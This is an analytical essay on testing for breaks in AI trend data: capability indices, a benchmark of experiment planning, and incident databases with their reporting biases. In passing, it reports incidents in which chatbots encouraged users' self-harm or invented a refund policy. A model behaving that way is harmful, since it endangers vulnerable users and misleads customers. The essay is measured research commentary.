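In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) looked for a break in the relationship between US AI patents and public interest in AI, measured by Google searches. They tested each month of 2022 as a possible break. Four of the months contained milestones: the releases of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White House's AI Bill of Rights, and ChatGPT. The other eight served as placebos.

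For each month, the researchers took the 12 months before and the 12 months after. They fitted one model to the whole period and a separate model to each half, then scored how much the separate models improved the predictions. A score above zero is evidence of a break.

| Month | Milestone | Score | Rank of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | None | 0.36 | 1 |
| April | DALL-E 2 | 0.13 | 2 |
| October | AI Bill of Rights | −1.66 | 5 |
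| August | Stable Diffusion | −3.13 | 9 |
| November | ChatGPT | −3.71 | 11 |

February, a month without a milestone, ranked first, and the ChatGPT month ranked eleventh. The average was −2.09 for milestone months and −2.26 for placebo months, so the milestones hardly stood out as a group. If Rafe and Das had tested only April, they might have reported that DALL-E 2 caused a break, but the February result makes that explanation much less convincing.

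The test can't rule out an effect of ChatGPT. Patent applications are usually published about 18 months after filing, so most of those prompted by ChatGPT would have appeared after the data ended. The periods for neighbouring months also share 23 of their 24 months, so the 12 scores are far from independent. Even if they were independent, a given month would rank first of 12 by luck about 8% of the time. A stronger test would use many more placebo dates, spread over several years.

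Rafe and Das also found that the estimated links between patents and searches changed most around ChatGPT's release. But their main score did not include this measure, and choosing it now because it picks out a famous event would repeat the error that the placebo dates were meant to prevent.

### A checklist for a claimed break

- Did the researchers choose the date before seeing the data? If they searched for it, did they repeat the whole search when they calculated the p-value?
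- Did they compare the break with a smooth curve as well as with a straight line?
- How many values come after the break, and does it survive without the newest ones?
- Did they allow for correlation between neighbouring errors?
- Does the break appear across a range of penalties, thresholds or assumed break rates?
- Do they give a range for the date?
- Does the known event stand out from placebo dates?
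- For a live alarm, how often would it sound if nothing had changed, and how long would it take to detect a break that mattered?

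## Applying the tests to AI capability data

The best-studied candidate for a break in AI capability is an apparent speed-up in 2024, visible in both the ECI and METR's time horizon. A second candidate, from December 2025, appears with only one of two ways of scoring the same experiments. In both cases, the measurement method could produce an apparent break even if capability rose steadily.

### How benchmark results become one score

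A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend. Early models score near zero on a hard one, and within a few years the best models get almost everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the equation that lets the ECI combine many benchmarks:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. Each AI model has one capability value. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and a slope, which is large when the benchmark's questions are similarly hard.

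Suppose capability rises by exactly 1 a year, and two benchmarks have the same difficulty of 3 but slopes of 1 and 3.

| Year | Capability | Score with slope 1 | Score with slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 27% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 99.8% |

On the benchmark with a slope of 3, the score rises from 5% to 95% in two years. An analyst with only that benchmark might well report a break, even though capability rose steadily.

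Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so Ho and colleagues searched for the values that best reproduce the actual scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link them. It doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the capability estimates onto a straight line or put a break into them.

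The results depend somewhat on the choice of benchmarks. Using all of them, capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, or roughly 13 points on the ECI's scale. When the researchers left out random groups of benchmarks, the figure was mostly between 0.43 and 0.64. They also checked whether companies had tuned their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Models came out 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and could easily be due to chance.

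A single number also doesn't show which tasks a model is better or worse at. Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. If Epoch AI added several coding benchmarks at once, these models' overall scores could rise even though the models hadn't changed.

### A speed-up planted in artificial data

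Ho and colleagues tested whether this method could detect a break by simulating several hundred AI models over a decade, with capability rising twice as fast from 2027. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks. They then estimated capabilities from those scores alone, fitted two lines to the frontier and searched for the date at which the slope changed. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor.

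With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected the doubled rate two to three months after it began. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

In simulations without any acceleration, the method also raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has doubled. Even if the method never misses a doubling, an alarm should raise her estimate only to about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

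On the real scores, the same procedure put a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 units a year after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. The researchers' threshold for reporting an acceleration was 2, so this did not count as a detection, but it would have with a threshold of 1.9.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI later repeated the search with scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, using only the 17 that set a new record. It fitted two lines that had to meet, tried 5,000 dates for the meeting point and chose 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. Epoch AI described this in its headline as a 90% acceleration, though the slopes give 85%.

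The bent line had a lower (better) BIC score than the straight line, 47.0 against 50.4, counting the date of the break as an estimated parameter. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the difference favours a bend by about six to one. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. This is decent evidence that the pace changed, but the size of the change is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate.

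The date of the break is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But OpenAI did not release the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, until 12 September 2024, so on this estimate the speed-up began before the release of the models supposed to have caused it.

The requirement that the lines meet may explain this. Epoch AI's separate line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above its line for the earlier kind of model on the day o1-preview and o1-mini came out in September. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if they are extended backwards. A method that allows only a bend has to start the steeper line early enough to reach the higher level, so it can date a September jump to the spring. An analyst who accepted the April date would look for a cause several months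 too early.

Estimates of growth in METR's time horizon all show an acceleration, but its size varies. With the same method, Epoch AI found that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier estimate from METR's researchers that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, which is a 75% acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's updated set of tasks, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, which is slightly more than twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Much of the variation is probably due to the choice of tasks and starting date.

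### A bend, a curve or two kinds of model

Epoch AI had earlier compared its bent line only with a straight one, so a smooth curve could have been the true explanation. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight explanations on four metrics. Three are built from straight lines: a single line, a line that may bend once, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five are smooth curves, ranging from one that steepens very gently to one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

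To imitate forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to ECI data up to June 2024 and measured how far it missed the scores of the following six months. It then added the next model to the data and repeated the test. Epoch AI chose six months as the main test period before seeing the results, so it could not choose the period to favor a particular curve.

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two assigned a best score to every day, either by holding the last record until the next one or by drawing a line between them. If companies release models more often in some periods, daily values keep those periods from getting more weight. The general conclusions were the same in all four versions.

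Growth was clearly too fast to fit a single line from 2023 onwards on three metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall, with a jump between the two groups and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. The data show that progress sped up, but they don't rule out a gradual acceleration, because several smooth curves did nearly as well on each metric.

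The fourth metric came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems. A single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in recent training. It also warns that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break.

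The three positive results aren't independent of one another. The mathematics index uses MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME, an American school competition. Ho and colleagues had combined all three of these benchmarks, among others, into the ECI's scale. Like METR's programming tasks, they have answers that a computer can check. This makes them suitable for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the correct ones. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

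If two separate lines are the right explanation, no trend changed its slope, and a new kind of model overtook an old one. This explanation has its own weakness, because the older line ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after which Epoch AI counts every model as a reasoning model. The two lines overlap for less than six months, so nobody can say whether models without reasoning would have continued to improve at 6 points a year. At about the same time, companies also began to use more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning to train each model, so "reasoning" is a label for several changes.

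The break would also have been hard to see as it happened. o1-preview and o1-mini scored about 136 and 137, inside the 90% interval that the older trend implied for September 2024. In December, o1 became the first model clearly above the interval. By the end of February 2025, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also above it. An analyst who waited for three such models would have had a detection delay of more than five months. The delay might have been longer without the later data used to estimate these intervals.

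### One set of experiments, two trends

The break of December 2025 comes from TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment design. They gave 20 models eight machine learning tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The tested model proposes an experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports the result. The first model then plans its next experiment, and the cycle repeats for up to 40 hours of computing on a single graphics processor. Separating the two jobs is meant to keep a model's coding skill from affecting its planning score.

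At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt was the baseline. Each model attempted each task six times. Jaffe and Sherburn derived two measures from the same runs.

The compute multiplier compares how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert finishes with a score that the model had reached after 20 of its 40 hours, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model finishes with a score that the expert had reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 0.25. The performance multiplier compares only final scores, on a scale where a very weak solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

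| Measure | Doubling time before 11 December 2025 | Doubling time since then |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 14.0 months (6.6 to 54) | 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) |
| Performance multiplier | 14.6 months for the whole period (8.4 to 29.8) | No separate estimate |

The brackets give 95% intervals, and the intervals before and after the break don't overlap. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. A doubling time of 14 months means growth of about 80% a year, while one of 3 months means growth of 1,500% a year. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half the expert's compute to reach the same result.

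### Why the metric decides

The two measures can disagree because progress on a research task usually slows over time. Suppose an expert reaches half of her final score in the first five hours of a 40-hour task and spends the remaining 35 hours on the other half. Suppose also that five successive models each score about 40% higher than the last.

| AI model | Final score | Hours the expert needs to reach it | Compute multiplier |
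|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 2 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.35 | 3 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.50 | 5 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.71 | 12 | 0.30 |
| E | 1.00 | 40 | 1.00 |

The compute multiplier rises by 50% from A to B and by 233% from D to E, though the final score improves at the same rate in both steps. The multiplier accelerates because each further improvement takes the expert more hours than the last.

This invented case doesn't prove that TasteVal's break arose in the same way. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to limit such effects by comparing each model with GPT-4, the human experts or Claude Opus 5, whichever was closest to it in time, and then converting the results to a common unit. The switch from GPT-4 to the experts falls around the end of 2024, a year before the break, so it can't easily explain the break's date. The switch to Opus 5 falls in the summer of 2026, within the steep period, and could affect the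 later slope.

Jaffe and Sherburn reported both the compute multiplier and the final score, which are useful for different purposes. If a laboratory's research is limited mainly by computing power, the compute multiplier is more relevant, because a planner who needs half as many experiments is as useful as twice the hardware. If the laboratory cares about the best result it can get from a fixed budget, the final score is more relevant. A forecaster should choose between them before looking at the trends. Otherwise, they could report the compute multiplier because they want to show a break, or the final score because they don't.

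The scan found no significant break in the final scores, but it could have missed a modest acceleration. Both results therefore fit a large change in efficiency and a small change in final quality.

A third measure comes from Jaffe and Sherburn, who asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions. This ability should help a model choose good experiments. The prediction errors fell gradually with each model generation, and a single smooth curve fitted them well. There is no obvious break, though they report no formal test for one.

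The ECI doesn't show a break at GPT-5.2 either. The model's strongest version scored 155.1, and Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models implied 155.0. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against the ECI instead of time, the break was still there. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points after it. Planning efficiency therefore improved faster relative to general capability, which a speed-up in general capability alone would not explain.

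The break is limited evidence about real research, partly because the tasks have quick, reliable scoring, which most research problems lack. The compute multipliers of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 fell by roughly half on versions of four tasks that hid the scoring rule. Both fell by a similar proportion, so hiding the rule may lower the trend without changing its slope, but two models are too few to settle that. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. If further progress depends on original ideas, the recent pace may not last.

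The measure also omits the computing a model uses to reason about its experiments, and counts only the computing used to run them. In a smaller comparison, Claude Opus 5 got a higher multiplier when it generated more text between experiments. Part of the improvement over time could therefore come from longer reasoning. But the best model's runs cost about $280 on average, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert's, so expensive reasoning isn't the main reason for its lead.

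The choice of metric can greatly change a forecast. Jaffe and Sherburn put their new growth rate into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In 51% of the original simulations, better research planning alone was enough to make AI progress faster and faster. The new rate raised that share to 88% and moved the median date for AI that far surpasses humans from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the steep trend will continue and that it applies to research inside leading companies.

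### Predictions of a plateau

Capability could also follow an S-curve, which steepens at first and then levels off. Early data are a poor guide to the level at which such a curve will flatten. For example, two S-curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 could both start at 1 and roughly double every year at first. After four years they would be at 13.9 and 15.8, a difference that ordinary scatter could hide. After ten years they would be at 91 and 506.

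None of the eight explanations compared in Epoch AI's report includes a plateau, so the comparison could not have favoured one. Scores from later models test for a plateau more directly. In February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156.2 on the ECI. By 9 June, according to Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, a gain of more than 6 points in four months. That gain would count against an S-curve fitted in February that showed the frontier close to its ceiling.

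A curve that is levelling off should also fall below a straight line fitted to the whole period. The last three records in Epoch AI's table are 0.3, 1.6 and 0.5 points above the line for reasoning models. No model in the table set another record between June and the middle of August, when the line had reached 164.5. This gap is little evidence of a plateau, since more than three months passed between o1 and the next record.

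These results count against a plateau in early 2026, but they don't exclude one at a higher level. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth in the time horizon will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. It argues that companies could increase this training very quickly only while it was a small part of the total. ECI scores up to June 2026 show no such slowdown, but the forecast period runs until the end of 2027.

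An S-curve is easier to defend when its limit is estimated independently of the data it is fitted to. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted one to the models' errors in predicting the results of experiments. No model can reduce that error to zero, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. They estimated the lower limit by repeating 24 experiments nine times each and measuring this variation. Nobody has a comparable estimate for general capability.

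### Errors that several metrics share

Agreement between metrics is less reassuring when the same problem could affect all of them. The ECI takes many scores from outside sources that tested models in different ways. Newer models may have been tested with better tools, more attempts or more computing power per answer. If testing conditions improved quickly in 2024, scores would have risen faster on many benchmarks at once, even if the models themselves had not improved faster. A user with the same tools would still get the better performance, so the faster rise is an artefact only if the question is about the model alone, rather than the model together with the tools, attempts and computing power it is given.

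When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores provide little information for the equation behind the ECI to estimate how hard the benchmark is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. A model that then does well on one of them could get too high an ECI score until more results come in.

METR's time horizon estimates are least precise at the high end. In the figures that Epoch AI used, o1's time horizon was 39 minutes, with a confidence interval from 18 to 84 minutes, so the upper limit was about five times the lower one. Claude Opus 4.5's was 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours, a ratio of about eleven. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Either a break or a slowdown among the newest models would therefore be hard to establish with this metric.

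Scoring can also create sudden changes in the results of a single test. Researchers call an ability "emergent" when small models lack it and larger ones have it, with little sign of it in between. Some of these jumps may come from marking answers only as right or wrong, which hides steady improvement on the separate steps of a task. Ho and colleagues cite a finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that the predictability of a model's performance depends on the metric used to score it.

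Marking answers on a continuous scale, with credit for partial success, removes this artefact but not every disagreement about breaks. All of TasteVal's tasks have continuous scores, yet the compute multiplier and the final score still lead to different conclusions. A pass mark can also be the right measure. A company that wants software to handle customers' payments gets little value from a program that almost works, so for that company the jump from failure to success is real, even when the underlying skill grew slowly.

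### Evidence from inside a company

If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should appear inside AI companies before it reaches released models. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's useful output. The estimate assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Kwa presents it as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

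METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report does not adequately support its assessment of the risks from automated research. Part of the report's evidence was a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR considers the survey weak because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR had previously found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thinks the argument leaves out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

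METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report it reviews relies substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Data from that monitoring might be the best available for finding a break early, but researchers outside the company can't test the data for breaks.

Public data can test Kwa's estimate only indirectly. If research had become twice as productive and nothing else limited progress, the ECI's frontier should have started rising faster. In June 2026 it was still close to a straight line, with the latest models slightly above that line. This doesn't refute the estimate, because computing power also limits progress and new methods take time to reach released models.

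### Which breaks are well supported

There is strong evidence that progress on programming and mathematics tests has been faster since 2024 than before. The finding holds across several ways of preparing the data, and a straight line predicts later results poorly on three metrics. The size of the change is much less certain, and the WeirdML V2 results suggest that the speedup may not extend to other kinds of work.

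This change was plausibly a break caused mainly by reasoning models. A separate line for reasoning models gives the best predictions, and a jump in September 2024 could produce the early date given by the joined lines. But smooth curves predict nearly as well, and Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning models from other models after seeing how well they performed. The data therefore do not establish that there was a sudden break.

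There is strong evidence of a break in December 2025 in how efficiently models plan experiments on TasteVal's eight tasks. There is little evidence of a break in general capability, since neither the final scores nor the ECI shows one at that date. Running the same test on new tasks with answers that are harder to check would be the best way to find out whether the break extends beyond these tasks.

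## What AI incident records can and cannot show

Researchers can't go back and record last year's unreported incidents the way they can run a new test on an old AI model. A break in incident data may therefore reflect only a change in the share of incidents that reach the database.

### From harm to database entry

Suppose a fraudster uses AI to imitate a woman's voice on the phone and persuades her father to send money. The case has to pass through six stages before it appears in a public database.

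1. Detection: the father realises that someone has cheated him.
2. Attribution: somebody works out that the voice came from an AI system and not from a human impersonator.
3. Recording: the family, the bank or the police write the case down.
4. Disclosure: the record becomes public, for instance through a newspaper or a lawsuit.
5. Capture: a volunteer or an automated search finds the public report.
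6. Scope: editors decide that the case fits the database's definition of an incident.

If 80% of cases pass each stage, only 26% reach the database. A change at any one stage changes the final count. If banks got better at recognising cloned voices and attributed 80% of voice-cloning frauds to AI instead of 40%, the number of recorded frauds would double even if the actual number stayed the same.

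Sudden harm is already more likely to get through the first stage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. Companies' automated monitors also miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

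Whether an incident is recorded can depend on very few people. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined the 962 incidents that the AIID held in March 2025. Most submitters had sent in one report, while a handful had sent in hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. If one of them took a new job, the count could fall for reasons unrelated to AI. News coverage also favours some companies over others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

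Incident databases differ in scope. The AIID includes alleged harm and near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. Their maintainers also have to decide whether a failure that affects many people counts as one incident or several, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show the size of this last problem in a case study in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, covering two conversations, and 12 for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. Three of the 12 summarised many cases, and one of those three drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Entries rose sixfold, while the estimated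 number of conversations rose at least 5,000-fold, probably in large part because of what a few organisations chose to publish.

A database can still show that a kind of harm occurs, and that it has occurred at least as often as recorded. It can also show a trend fairly accurately if the share of incidents it misses stays constant. For example, if a database misses 90% of incidents every year, its count will still double when the number of incidents doubles.

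### How reporting can imitate rising severity

Incident records can mislead when the share of incidents they miss changes, especially if it changes more for mild incidents than for severe ones. Suppose 90 mild incidents and 10 severe ones occur each year. The database records all the severe ones, but its coverage of mild ones falls from 60% in the first year to 30% in the second. Recorded incidents would fall from 64 to 37, and the severe share of them would rise from about 16% to 27%, even though the actual incidents were equally numerous and severe in both years.

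| Situation | Mild incidents recorded | Severe incidents recorded | Total | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 54 | 10 | 64 | 16% |
| Second year | 27 | 10 | 37 | 27% |
| Second year, if twice as many incidents occurred | 54 | 20 | 74 | 27% |

The reported severe share rises from 16% to 27%, although the true share is 10% in both years. A careful analyst might notice that the total has fallen and suspect the reporting. The last row doesn't offer that clue, because the total grows from 64 to 74 while the severe share jumps. Incidents seem to be growing slowly in number and suddenly becoming more severe, but the actual mix of incidents hasn't changed.

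Reporting of mild incidents could well fall as journalists lose interest in errors that have become common. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an insurance report, suggests that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. It contrasts a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with wrongful-death cases in 2025. An invented refund policy might not make the news now, so fading interest could raise the share of recorded incidents that are severe, but it could not explain why deaths began to appear.

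*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating the limits of what missing incidents could change, which an analyst can do without knowing which incidents are missing. The second year has 37 records, of which 10 are severe. If 20% of all incidents went unrecorded, about nine are missing, and the true severe share is between 22% (if all nine were mild) and 42% (if all nine were severe). If half of all incidents went unrecorded, the limits widen to 14% and 64%. In that case, a recorded rise from 16% to 27% could appear even if the true share had stayed the same or fallen.

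### Self-driving cars: a comparison with official reports

For most kinds of AI harm, nobody has a complete record to compare with the database. Self-driving cars in California are an exception. Every company that tests them on public roads must report each collision within ten days and also report the miles its cars drive.

Abraham and colleagues compared these official reports with the AIID. They had 75 AIID incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, and 793 official collision reports. Their comparison starts in January 2019 and covers 85 months by their count, although the dates they state span only 74. The official series reached 22 collisions in a month, while the AIID recorded at most four incidents in any month.

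The two series barely move together. Their correlation is 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the official count accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the AIID count. Because news reports might arrive late, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The strongest correlation, 0.199 at a two-month shift, was still not statistically significant.

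They then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and recent trend of the count. The two series were assigned the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

This figure makes the AIID look slightly worse than it is. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and those months automatically went into a phase that the official series never entered. Agreement was still poor in the other 39 months, when the phases matched about 13 times, against roughly eight expected by chance.

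Breaks matched little better. The researchers ran the same search, PELT with the same penalty, on both series.

| Series | Breaks found |
|---|---|
| AIID | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 |
| Official collision reports | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

Only two of the five official breaks appear in the AIID. One of them, in November 2024, is within a few months of the end of the data, where breaks are hardest to establish.

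The robotaxi company Cruise is the clearest example of a missed break. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's collisions in the official reports fell from six to eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average for self-driving cars rose slightly over the following six months because the accident attracted so much coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but an analyst using only the AIID could not have known that a major fleet had stopped operating.

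The mismatch also arises because the two sources cover different events. The 75 AIID incidents come from several states and include some that could never appear in California's collision reports. One concerns a navigation app during a wildfire, and another concerns claims that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. A fairer test would compare only collisions of test vehicles in California. The match might then be closer, though even fewer incidents would remain.

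Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from the same records by reading them. They excluded incidents with Tesla cars, which had human supervision, and identified three events in the remaining reports: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023. Cruise's arrival falls six months after one break in the official series, and its exit two months after another. This suggests that experts can use case details to tell when a company starts or stops operating. But the researchers also had the official series, so a proper test would give the records to experts who had not seen it.

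### Correcting for exposure, delay and attention

Analysts can correct raw counts for exposure, reporting delay and media attention, if they have the right data.

For self-driving cars, the measure of exposure is miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the AIID recorded 39 self-driving incidents while companies reported 23.4 million test miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. Abraham and colleagues found that the count stayed flat over this period while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. They conclude that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because a trend this strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time even if the rate had no real trend. The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California, so the two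 figures don't quite match.

For most AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of exposure comparable to miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining partial sources, such as surveys and census data, and comparing growth in harm with growth in exposure. If harm triples while exposure doubles, harm per use has risen by 50%. But if exposure could have grown anywhere from twofold to tenfold, the change in harm per use could be anything from a 50% rise to a 70% fall. Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate when plausible values for a quantity differ by more than a factor of 100.

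Correcting for delay matters most at the end of a series, where recent incidents are still missing. Analysts call this correction nowcasting:

estimated final count = incidents recorded so far ÷ share normally recorded by now

If the database has six incidents for last month and normally has 40% of a month's incidents by this point, the estimated total is 15. The calculation requires the event date and report date of each past incident. It also magnifies noise, because one extra record raises the estimate by 2.5.

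Correcting for reporting delays can itself create a false jump if reporting speeds up. Suppose 15 incidents happen every month, but new editors raise the share recorded within a given time from 40% to 80%. The database then contains 12 incidents, and an analyst who still divides by 40% gets 30, so the estimate doubles even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. Delays do change this much in practice, as deepfake incidents often took years to reach the AIID before 2019, while the median delay since 2021 has been one day.

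Media attention is the hardest influence on incident counts to correct for. Analysts can measure attention by Google searches for a topic, estimate how strongly it correlates with the number of recorded incidents, and subtract the part of the count associated with it. This works only if attention increases reporting and is not itself caused by harm. When faked images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, people searched for "deepfake" because of a real incident, so correcting for searches would remove some of the real harm from the count along with the effect of publicity.

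Abraham and colleagues made no such correction for self-driving cars, arguing that bursts of coverage are short and don't systematically bias reporting. Their Cruise example suggests otherwise, since coverage pushed the count up while collisions fell.

### The deepfake break of March 2022

Abraham and colleagues applied all three corrections to deepfakes, which are AI-made images, videos or recordings that imitate real people. They used 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Their statistical model predicted each month's count from the availability of deepfake software, the number of Google searches and a smooth trend over time. They then searched for breaks in the difference between the actual and predicted counts.

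The adjusted incident series shows a lasting rise beginning in March 2022. For the remaining 43 months, it averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean for the whole period. The raw count did not surge until 2023, so the corrections put the break about a year earlier.

A low period followed by a higher one appeared with every setting they tried, but the date was less stable.

| Setting | Start of the higher period |
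|---|---|
| Main analysis | March 2022 |
| Older software loses half its weight every 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Older software loses half its weight every 24 months | September 2021 |
| Lower penalty for each break | January 2023 |

The third row should match the first, because the main analysis also used 24 months and the same penalty. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The checks therefore support a rise sometime between late 2021 and early 2023, but not a particular month.

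They also cast doubt on the claim that the change was irreversible. With the lower penalty, the series has another break in early 2025, after which the adjusted level is back near its average. The raw count peaked in those months at 13.2 incidents a month, but the measure of available software had grown too. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk itself had returned to normal.

Much depends on the measure of exposure, which counts the stars users have given eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A star works like a bookmark, so the count reflects programmers' interest but not how many deepfakes people made. It also leaves out commercial apps. Publicity can bring a program more stars, so the measure of exposure overlaps with the measure of attention.

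The researchers also rescaled the measure to run from 10 to 100, so it can grow at most tenfold. Recorded incidents rose 66-fold, from 0.2 a month in the earliest years to 13.2 in 2025. If the use of deepfake tools had also grown 66-fold, with no change in harm per use, adjusting for this measure would still have left most of the increase looking like higher risk.

The two face-swapping programs that Abraham and colleagues link to the March 2022 break, Roop and FaceFusion, came out too late to explain a rise that began that month. The paper's appendix describes Roop as the tool that set off a viral surge in 2023, and FaceFusion came out that year as well. A faked video of Ukraine's president surrendering did circulate in March 2022, but choosing it as the cause after the fact would be no better, because almost any month contains some event that seems to fit.

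The study also tested whether 22 laws, company policies and other measures affected deepfake incidents, by comparing the three months before each with the three months after. Incidents fell by a large and statistically significant amount after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020. But the AIID was recording only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so each three-month period contained about one. One incident more or less could have changed the result, so this is weak evidence that the policy worked.

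### Before and after ChatGPT

A much larger study, *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026), reports a break at ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. It splits 3,494 records from the OECD's monitor, covering January 2014 to October 2024, at that date and counts 1,288 incidents in the 107 months before the release and 2,206 in the 23 months after it.

Those figures give 12.0 and 95.9 incidents a month, an eightfold rise, but the paper repeatedly calls it a 4.6-fold rise. Its yearly counts don't fit those figures either. It lists 892 incidents in 2023 and 198 in 2024 up to October, a total of 1,090, so the other 1,116 would all have to be from December 2022.

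The discrepancy affects the paper's conclusion that the increase is a genuine structural change, which is based on reporting staying high through October 2024. But 198 incidents in ten months is about 20 a month, compared with 74 a month in 2023. If the yearly counts are right, 2023 looks more like an outlier than the start of a lasting increase.

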